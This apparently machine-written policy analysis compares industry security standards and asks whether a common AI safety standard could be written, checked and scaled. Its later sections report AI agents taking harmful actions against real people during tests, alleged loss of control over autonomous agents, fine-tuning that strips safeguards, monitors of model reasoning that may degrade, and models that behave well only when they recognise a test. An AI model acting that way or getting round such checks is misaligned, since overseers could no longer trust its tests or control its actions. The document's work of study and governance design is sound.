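| Web certificates | Certificate authorities and browser makers | Detailed technical rules | Auditors, browsers and the public | Removal from browsers | Same rules and checks | Good on compliance, weak on attacks |
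| Responsible Care | Trade association | Management practices | The firm; auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, long unused | Same codes; most members were large | Good, and mostly unfavourable |
| INPO | Nuclear operators' institute | Expert judgement of performance | Staff and other operators | Higher premiums; a report to the regulator | No small operators | Good record, no comparison group |
| NERC since 2007 | Industry, with federal approval | Specific operating rules | Regional bodies and regulator | Fines | Smallest generators exempt | Suggestive |
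| ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 | Standards bodies; accountants | Firm chooses many controls | Auditor the firm pays | Lost customers | Same rules, shorter audits | Weak on breaches |
| NIST AI framework | Federal agency | 72 outcomes, no limits | Nobody | A possible legal defence | Same text, used flexibly | Very little |
| EU code for AI models | Independent experts | Set process; developer picks limits | Developer and AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | Mostly outside the safety chapter | Too early |
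| Frontier AI pledges | Developers and governments | General promises | Mostly the developer | Bad publicity | Mostly not covered | Fair on disclosure, none on harm |

No single column separates the successes from the failures, and eleven cases are too few for a statistical test.

### RAND's four elements

Mitch and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, looked for common features in American security regimes that protect chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, health records, payment card data and government information. They counted seven regimes, although their list has eight. They also reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025.

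They concluded that a regime needs four elements:

- Institutional capacity means legal powers, expertise and enough staff. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers over a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023.
- Security requirements tell firms what to protect and how well. They also need updating: officials left the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant.
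- Compliance verification means finding out what firms actually do. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own security, but a 2019 audit found basic protections missing at some of them. Many contractors now need an outside assessment.
- Enforcement gives firms a reason to comply, through fines, bad publicity, or the loss of a licence or contract.

Mitch and colleagues also recommend proportionality, which means matching the requirements to a firm's risk and its capacity to comply.

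The researchers found that regimes with a weak element had less compliance and more security gaps. But firms publish so little about their security that the researchers could not say which regimes protected best. Every regime had all four elements to some extent, so the study can't show what happens when one is absent. Researchers who already know that a regime performed badly can also usually find an element to blame.

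### Gatekeepers and independent checks

Browser makers are the best example of a gatekeeper willing to exclude firms, though they had this power before they used it. According to *Mission Accomplished?* (2017), a study of web security, DigiNotar was the first certificate authority that browsers removed from their trusted lists, in 2011.

*Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues) later tested 240 million certificates for technical errors. Among authorities that had issued over 100,000 certificates, browsers were more likely to have removed those with high error rates. A working sanction should produce this pattern, though browsers had removed only a few authorities by then.

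Card networks have similar power over shops, yet many firms let their controls lapse between assessments. Unlike browser makers, the banks that supervise shops would lose fees by cutting them off. A gatekeeper's motives therefore seem to matter as much as its power. Firms can also be made to comply without a gatekeeper. Electricity companies, for example, now follow NERC's rules under threat of fines.

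Inexpensive checks help when there are many firms. Kumar and colleagues' free program can test 327,000 certificates an hour on one processor core, so a 32-core computer could test all 240 million in less than a day. Nobody could inspect five million shops that quickly. But expensive checks can also work if the industry is small and rich enough, as INPO's inspections appear to have done.

Independent assessment is more important than low cost, because firms that assess themselves tend to judge themselves generously. When American health officials began to audit organisations that had assessed themselves, they found many without basic safeguards for patients' records. Frontier AI developers also assess themselves under their voluntary pledges. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that they define safety, judge whether they have achieved it, and interpret the results.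 *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, adds that a company's attestation means little unless a trusted outside body verifies it.

Even so, outside auditors made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents at Responsible Care's members. Andrew King is more favourable in the Tuck School of Business article, where he suggests that the programme improved after it added outside checks and a system for disciplining members. He cites a 2005 paper that found members were more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste. But outside certification only began that year, so the paper can't have measured its effects. The two later studies, by Vidovic and colleagues and Li and colleagues, used data up to 2010 and are better evidence on this point.

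An independent check is useful only if a company can fail it for performing poorly. Responsible Care's auditors looked at management systems rather than emissions. The pollution auditors in Gujarat measured emissions against a legal limit, and reforming their audits led plants to pollute less.

### Specific rules and regular revision

Specific rules are easier to check, and they also suit firms without experts. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for protecting classified information were easier to follow because they were unambiguous. Small health care providers struggled to complete their own risk assessments under the more flexible HIPAA rules.

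Flexible standards can leave gaps. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), the government edition of Pye Tait's study, included 53 organisations that held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials. Forty-two per cent of them said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the result suggests that a firm can have a certified security management system without all the protections the British government considers basic.

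But detailed rules don't guarantee good results. The payment card standard is among the most specific in the table, yet Verizon's data suggest that most firms fail to keep every control in place. INPO avoided checklists and appears to have done better. It could work without them because its inspectors knew enough to judge a plant's operations as a whole, but few industries can afford such inspectors. A specific rule can also suit a site badly, as in Mitch and colleagues' example of a university that stores dangerous chemicals in one building. A rule that every site must have a perimeter fence would make the university enclose much of its campus, when good locks on that building would protect the chemicals better.

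A standard needs regular revision to stay relevant, as the outdated guidance for chemical plants shows. The card industry has revised its standard many times, but revision can't make firms comply. Each revision also gives firms more work, which is hardest on small ones. Cyber Essentials may have found a reasonable compromise by reviewing its technical controls every year while keeping the same five subjects.

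### Regulators and shared exposure

INPO and NERC both worked better with a regulator behind them. The connected-device code had little effect on most manufacturers before Parliament made parts of it compulsory. But browsers enforce their rules without a regulator, and HIPAA's regulator still found widespread violations. A regulator helps if it has the staff to find violations and firms believe it will act.

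Enforcement can work without frequent punishment. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators mostly used the threat of penalties to get problems fixed, and kept actual penalties for serious or repeated violations. A small number of fines could therefore mean that a regime is working well or that nobody is looking for violations, and independent checks are the only way to find out which.

The EU's code for AI models also has a regulator behind it, although Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act relies more heavily on codes and standards than earlier European product laws did. For developers outside such a law, courts could partly fill the regulator's role, though lawsuits usually come after the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that tort law already gives voluntary AI standards legal force.

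Governments often wait for a disaster before they regulate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, gives the example of a medicine that killed over 100 Americans in 1937. The United States then required approval for new drugs before sale. Aviation was a partial exception. Industry leaders supported federal rules in 1926 because they thought air travel could not reach its commercial potential without them. Major crashes later led to stricter standards.

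Those aviation leaders recognised that one company's failure could damage the whole industry. Nuclear operators had the same concern, which seems to have helped INPO. But chemical and electricity companies were also exposed to each other's mistakes, and their voluntary programmes had much weaker results.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists free riding among the reasons that self-regulation fails. Suppose a safety programme costs a firm $10 million and removes a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the firm $500 million and each of its 19 rivals $100 million. The programme is worth $24 million to the industry but only $5 million to the firm, so the firm has no financial reason to pay for it.

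Shared exposure therefore gives an industry a good reason to set up a scheme, but may not give each member enough reason to comply. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts the same problem among AI developers and proposes compulsory insurance as one solution. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to check every developer.

The cases suggest that a baseline needs a check that poor performers can fail, and someone with both the power and the motive to act on the result. Browsers have both, and INPO did too once the nuclear regulator was prepared to close a plant. The payment card system has the power but not always the motive, and Responsible Care had neither in its first decade. This judgement rests on a few cases in very different industries, and safer technology or government rules may explain some of the apparent successes.

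### Adoption, compliance and reduced harm

A standard can succeed or fail in three different ways. Adoption is how many firms join the scheme or accept its rules. Compliance is how many of them do what the rules require. Reduced harm means fewer accidents, thefts or other losses than there would have been without the standard. Most published evidence covers only adoption or compliance:

| Case | Adoption | Compliance | Reduced harm |
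|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards | Required of firms that handle card data | High at annual validation, low at interim checks | No fair comparison |
| Cyber Essentials | Certificates equal to 3.3% of employers | Little direct testing | Fewer insurance claims, but no fair comparison |
| Web certificates | Required by the main browsers | Far fewer technical errors | Not measured |
| Responsible Care | 160 of about 1,500 firms in 1996 | Mostly self-reported | No fall in pollution; possibly fewer accidents |
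| INPO | All nuclear operators | Confidential grades | Fewer emergency shutdowns, but no comparison group |
| White House AI pledges | 16 companies | Average disclosure score of 53% | Not measured |

Even adoption can be hard to count. IT Brief UK quotes a software executive who says only 5 per cent of businesses report following Cyber Essentials, citing DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*. The share with certificates is lower, perhaps because some firms follow the scheme without paying for certification. In DSIT's evaluation, 13 per cent of organisations that had never been certified had used the scheme's published guidance.

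Compliance with a standard can fall even when adoption doesn't, as happened with payment cards. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports that the share of firms in Verizon's data with every control in place fell from 55.4 per cent in 2016 to 27.9 per cent in 2019, although firms that took cards had to accept the standard throughout. Verizon says many of them took a "fire and forget" approach, installing a control without testing whether it kept working. Verizon sells compliance services, so it has an interest in finding problems, but its explanation fits the gap between interim checks and final assessments.

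The best compliance data come from web certificates. Kumar and colleagues checked certificates against 220 rules, scoring each only on the rules in force when it was issued. The share with errors fell from 12.4 per cent in 2012 to 0.02 per cent in 2017, partly because a few careful certificate authorities grew rapidly. Let's Encrypt, the largest, had made errors in only 13 of its 37 million current certificates. But the number of faulty certificates also fell, from about 287,000 to 23,000, while the total number of certificates rose from 2.3 million to 102 million.

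These figures measure how well authorities filled in certificates, and many of the errors were harmless. The program can't detect whether an authority checked who controlled a domain or kept its keys safe, so an authority with a very low error rate can still have a serious failure such as eMudhra's weak keys.

A widely adopted standard can also do little to reduce harm, because its effect shrinks at each step between certification and prevented attacks. Suppose 90 per cent of firms hold a security certificate, but only 40 per cent of those keep the controls in place all year. Then only 36 per cent of all firms are protected. If half of those protected firms would have used the controls anyway, the standard has changed what only 18 per cent of firms do. If the controls stop half the attacks on firms that use them, and the other firms have no protection, successful attacks fall by only about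 a tenth.

The controls may also miss the real cause of harm, or attackers may find a way around them. Chris Novak of Verizon said on the PCI Security Standards Council's blog that firms that stayed compliant did not necessarily have more effective controls. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker reviews sixty years of attempts to secure computers through standards and testing and calls the approach "at best a partial success", though Baker thinks it is still the closest thing to an answer anyone has found.

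### Four ways to treat small firms

The payment card standard holds small firms to the same rules as large ones but requires less proof of compliance. This protects customers in principle and saves the cost of millions of audits. The weakness is that the card brands know least about the shops that are least likely to have security staff.

Other baselines reduce the number of rules. Texas does this by headcount, regardless of how much sensitive data a firm holds. FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, instead sorts services into three tiers by how much damage a breach could do. A two-person company that stored police records would have to meet strict requirements. This matches the risk better, but someone has to assess the possible damage, and a small company may not be able to afford the top tier.

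Exemptions based on size work well when the measure of size is a good guide to danger. The American rules for chemical plants, which lapsed in 2023, applied only to sites with at least a set quantity of dangerous chemicals. This made sense because a tonne of chlorine is equally dangerous whether a large or small company owns it. A revenue threshold has no such link to the hazard. Any fixed threshold also gives firms a reason to stay just below it.

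Small certificate authorities must follow the same rules as large ones, because they can do as much damage. But Kumar and colleagues found that nearly half of the organisations they studied had errors in at least 10 per cent of their certificates, and most of these had issued fewer than 1,000. Small issuers with high error rates were no more likely than others to be discussed on the main public forum for such problems, so they seem to have received less scrutiny.

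Large customers can also push small firms to adopt a standard. In DSIT's evaluation, 15 per cent of Cyber Essentials users required their suppliers to hold a certificate, and another 33 per cent were considering it. Customer requirements reach firms that regulators don't have time to visit, and customers can apply them only to suppliers that pose enough risk to justify the cost.

However, the supplier usually has to pay, and may decide the contract isn't worth it. Mitch and colleagues report that security rules have deterred some small businesses from American defence work. Where the government could not relax the rules, it offered free advice and training. Customer pressure also doesn't affect firms that sell only to the public, since few individual shoppers will ask to see a security certificate.

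## Whether a common AI safety standard could be written, checked and scaled to every developer

Standards bodies could write a useful AI safety standard today, but most of it would concern security, records and incident reports. Researchers have not agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, or on what evidence would show that it will behave as its developer intends. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most AI risk standards predate frontier AI and assume that a system has a narrow purpose.

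### What the standard could already require

Access control is the easiest part. Any developer can limit who may copy or change its models, require a second login step, and close the accounts of staff who leave. The payment card standard, Cyber Essentials and the European standard EN 304 223 all contain wording that an AI standard could borrow.

Established ways of protecting model weights, such as encryption, logging and a short list of authorised staff, will stop most criminals. A foreign intelligence service is much harder to keep out, and no two-person firm could do it. The standard would therefore have to specify which attackers it is meant to stop, as Cyber Essentials does.

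Developers could also agree on one form for reporting incidents, in place of the differing rules in California, New York and the EU. They would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. A rule limited to released products would not have covered those alleged cases.

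Developers can also document what a model is for, how they trained it, which tests they ran and where it tends to fail. Signatories to the EU's code of practice already commit to documenting much of this.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the practices it considers most urgent for frontier developers on 12 October 2026. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that rapid progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. A standard that applied only from release would therefore start too late. AISI doesn't want to impose requirements itself, but hopes agreed practice will later inform formal standards.

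During one of AISI's own hacking tests, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. A standard could require the same of anyone who runs such tests. But these controls are only a few months old, so nobody knows how well they will work with more capable agents.

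OpenAI would go further and require structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. Ideally each document would be a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats this as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge in complex ways that make it difficult to argue as rigorously as those industries do. Standards bodies could require the document now, but they could not yet explain what would make its argument good enough.

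### Testing for dangerous abilities

In July 2026, a network of government bodies representing nine countries and the European Union published the document that comes closest to agreed testing practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as the network's first, written to help outside testers and make their results easier to compare.

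NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that testers define exactly what they want to measure before they choose a test. They should check that the test isn't so easy that every leading model gets nearly full marks, and consider whether the questions might have been in the model's training data. If another AI model grades the answers, people should also grade a sample to see whether the results agree.

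The document also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of a set of hacking problems when a tester simply asks, and 45 per cent after the tester improves the instructions and allows more attempts. If the limit were 30 per cent, a developer could pass by testing carelessly. NAAIMES calls for testers to record each change and its effect on the score. This record helps another tester judge whether the effort was serious, but a standard would still have to specify how much effort is enough.

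Its scope is narrow. It covers automatically graded tests, mostly of what a model can do, and leaves out several kinds that matter for severe risks:

- tests of agents that use tools over a long task
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- experiments on how much a model helps a person do something dangerous

It also leaves out how to interpret the results, so laboratories that get similar scores could still disagree about whether to release a model. The network plans to work on agents next.

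### Checking a developer's safety claims

Claims about alignment are difficult to audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, sets out a chain of claims, including that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. An auditor can't confirm such claims by repeating a single measurement.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's analysis of misalignment risk (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods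 would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited becomes weaker with each new model. A certificate based on that argument should expire when the next model arrives, whereas an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lasts three years.

A common standard could also fix reviewers' terms of access in advance and bar developers from vetoing publication. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reviewer without access to the internal version might have been more favourable. The company could veto publication. It removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions, but good reviews are less credible when a developer can block bad ones.

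More access doesn't always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In November, after seeing extensive private data, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. If informed experts can't be sure whether a model has crossed a company's own threshold, a certifier applying a common threshold would have the same trouble.

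Monitoring a model in use could make up for weak tests. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One useful source of such evidence is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

Such sources may not stay dependable. AISI warned in May, in its *Loss of Oversight* report, that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Many of the techniques are also new, and researchers don't yet understand well how effective they are or where they fail.

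A prescriptive requirement could become less effective even if developers comply with it fully. Under a clause such as "the developer shall monitor the model's written reasoning", a compliant developer's monitoring might catch 90 out of 100 dangerous actions this year and 60 next year. An outcome-based clause could require a monitor to catch at least 90 out of 100, but a test with planted examples would measure only how well the monitor caught those examples.

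### The dispute over a common yardstick

A single number that every developer could measure would avoid some of these problems. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Under this proposal, developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed level.

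Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the long first stage of training. Developers split the text into words or parts of words, called tokens. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and *p* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(*p*) over all tokens

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to guessing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss on its private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects the next important abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.7.

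Outside OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls the measure a natural metric to track and set limits around (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz adds that its trend within one developer's models is informative even if nobody can use it to compare developers.

But a common limit works only if developers' scores are comparable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in reply and pointed out that each laboratory tests on its own code. How a model splits text into tokens also affects its score. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. One splits the file into 1,000 tokens, for an average loss of 0.90 per token, and the other splits it into 1,250, for an average of 0.72. If developers had to stop when the average fell below 0.8, only the second would have to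 stop.

A neutral body could fix much of this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character. The other main objection would remain because, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

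OpenAI's history supports that objection. Mowshowitz notes that its pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved greatly. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have held back little of that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of the gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best open models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result applied to the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a year of progress would take about two years under a limit on perplexity, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9. The limit might slow progress less than that, because developers would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover. Perplexity could therefore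 be one measurement in a standard, but it would be a poor pass mark by itself. Kaplan also proposes independent testers and evaluators who work inside the laboratories.

### Why a developer's size says little about its risk

Suppose complying with a standard costs every developer $200,000 a year, whatever its size. A firm with $2 million in annual revenue would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance, while a firm with $10 billion would spend 0.002 per cent. Exempting the small firm would remove an unfair burden, but nobody can assume that the danger of a firm's models is proportional to its revenue.

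Instead of building its own model, a small AI firm can download one with open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to use, and run it on rented computers. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. An ability that only a few large companies can offer now may be available to a two-person firm in about half a year.

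The firm can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though by less. A firm that only wanted a better customer-service assistant could therefore release a less safe model without realising it.

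A large headcount is also not a reliable sign of high risk. A bank with 50,000 employees that uses a chatbot to summarise meetings creates less danger than two people who publish a model trained to find security flaws.

### Tiers by capability and use

A better approach would base the requirements on what the model can do, what it controls and how the developer releases it. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* took a similar view, and did not expect developers of lower-risk systems to adopt the full range of frontier measures. A common standard might look like this:

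| | Small app maker | Fine-tuner | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Five people sell a hiring tool built on a supplier's model | Two people adapt an open model and publish the result | A company trains its own leading models |
| Security | Basic access controls | Also controls on who can alter or publish weights | Defences against well-funded thieves |
| Tests | Accuracy and bias in hiring | The original model's safety tests, repeated on the new version | Dangerous abilities, safeguards and alignment, during training as well as before release |
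| Incidents | Tell customers and the supplier | Also tell the site that hosts the model | Also tell the government, including about incidents in testing |
| Check | Self-attestation, with random audits | Outside test of the published model | Outside experts with access to staff and records |

A firm would move up if its product became more dangerous. For example, if the app maker built an agent that could make bank payments, it would need to test how the agent uses that power.

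This scheme's weakness is that it relies on the unsettled tests described above to assign tiers. A workable shortcut would be to give a fine-tuned model the same tier as the original unless tests justified a lower one. This would cover cases that the EU's threshold for modified models can miss, such as a firm that uses very little computing power to remove a model's safeguards.

Sharing the work of testing could reduce costs for small firms. If testing one widely used model costs $2 million and the 1,000 firms that build on it split the cost equally, each pays $2,000. The firms would still have to test their own changes to the model, but free software such as AISI's Inspect makes that cheaper. AISI summarises advice from France's evaluation institute, which recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only if they reveal something. A two-person firm might run a day of automated tests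 and call in an outside expert only after a worrying result.

Even for large companies, coverage is unsettled. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make in implementing its frontier AI law.

Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, published in September 2024, set out ten guardrails for all organisations that develop or use AI, covering areas such as accountability, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The government also consulted on making similar guardrails compulsory for high-risk uses. In October 2025 it replaced the standard with shorter guidance built around six practices, with one version for organisations new to AI and a more detailed version. In its National AI Plan that December, the government relied mainly on existing laws and did not go ahead with the compulsory guardrails.

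Few manufacturers followed the British code for connected devices, and it later became stricter. Australia's standard became simpler and stayed voluntary. Simpler guidance probably suits small businesses better, but it doesn't give them a reason to comply. Australia had neither a certificate that customers could ask for nor a gatekeeper that required compliance.

### Who could insist on it

Several kinds of company and public body control something that AI developers need:

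| Possible gatekeeper | What it could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Refuse computing power for large training runs | Developers with their own data centres; cheap fine-tuning |
| Model suppliers | Cut off firms that break safety terms | Firms that use downloaded models |
| App stores | Remove an app from phones | Websites, business software and downloads |
| Insurers | Refuse cover or charge more | Firms that go without insurance |
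| Public buyers | Refuse contracts | Firms that don't sell to government |

Cloud providers look like the strongest gatekeepers because training a frontier model takes a huge amount of computing power. A provider can see how much a customer rents but can't easily tell what the customer is training, and a customer could split the work between providers. Like the banks that supervise shops, providers would lose revenue by cutting off a customer, and some compete with the developers they would judge.

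App stores could act faster, since they can remove a product without waiting for a court. However, many AI apps run their models on remote servers, so the developer could replace a tested model with an untested one without visibly changing the app.

Insurers have a financial reason to check whether developers meet the standard, but only for losses up to the policy limit. A start-up with few assets may decide it has little to protect and go uninsured.

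Public buyers could set requirements without new legislation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that AISI help define what the government needs from firms that test AI, especially for critical infrastructure. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, could then approve the firms that qualify, and its approval might help them win private customers too. This would build the supply of competent checkers that a common standard needs. But a developer that never sells to the government could ignore the requirements.

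Foreign developers are harder to hold to a standard. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament, notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. A British app store or ministry could refuse a Chinese developer's product, but a British cloud provider has no leverage over a company that trains its models on its own chips in China.

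Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A browser can stop trusting a certificate authority because it checks certificates on every visit to a site, but a downloaded model can run on a private computer without any outside check. A hosting site can delete the original file, but people can keep sharing their copies. The standard would therefore have to apply before publication, perhaps by requiring stricter tests for open weights than for a model that the developer can withdraw. The committee lists weak safeguards for such irreversible releases among ten gaps in Britain's rules.

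### Private standards or public enforcement

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for relying mainly on private standards. They accept that an ideal system would be democratic, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce, but say these aims conflict. For example, public accountability takes time, and the people with the most expertise often have interests of their own. They therefore favor comparing private standards with regulation as each works in practice. They think standards are better because experts write them, rival standards can compete, committees can revise them quickly, and companies in different countries can adopt the same text.

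Voluntary standards can work across borders, since a foreign developer can follow a standard that its own government has never adopted. The claim that they can be developed quickly is doubtful, given how late the standards for the EU's AI Act were.

Mueller and Yoo concede that standards don't bind anyone, that industry can capture the process, and that the public may have little say. They believe good procedures and government support can manage these problems. But they mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation and leave out mixtures of the two, such as the American electricity rules that industry drafts and a regulator enforces.

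Mitch and colleagues at RAND do consider mixtures. They set out four ways to improve security at American AI developers, and judged the trade-offs as follows:

| Option | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress requires them of high-risk developers; officials inspect and can suspend operations | High | High | High |
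| Approval for federal use | Developers meet one of three tiers before selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets rules, and outside assessors audit members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Officials share intelligence and expertise; firms choose their own practices | Low | Low | Low |

They suggest that strict government standards may be worth the cost if policymakers think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that an industry scheme may be enough if policymakers think the danger is smaller. The ratings are judgements based on other industries, and they concern security rather than everything that could make a model unsafe.

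The rating for industry certification also depends on why firms would join, which Mitch and colleagues expect to be mainly to protect their reputations. If insurers and large customers refused to deal with uncertified developers, more firms would comply, though a consortium might still write lenient rules to keep its members.

Critics say voluntary arrangements bind only the companies that agree to them, and only while those companies remain willing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a developer disagree about safety. The committee wants legal powers to fill those gaps, and argues that the government, which is answerable to Parliament, should decide how much risk society accepts.

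Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but it had no legal power to demand it. A British law might not have solved the problem either, since the developers were American and their own government had made the request.

Another criticism is that, even if every developer signed, a model that can recognise a test might behave well only while being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report, noting that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes.

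Suppose that 1 in every 100 models has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that all the others pass the test. If the dangerous models recognise the test and pass too, a buyer learns nothing from a pass, because the chance that the model is dangerous is still 1 per cent. If the test catches half of the dangerous models, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. A buyer's confidence in a pass should therefore depend on how often the test catches deceptive models. Researchers can measure that only on models they have deliberately made deceptive, which may differ from models that became deceptive by accident.

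This objection doesn't apply to requirements for access control, weight security or incident reporting, because an assessor can check those without trusting the model. A certificate could cover them and state that it doesn't certify the model as safe. Buyers might miss the distinction, just as many mistake a SOC 2 report for a certificate.
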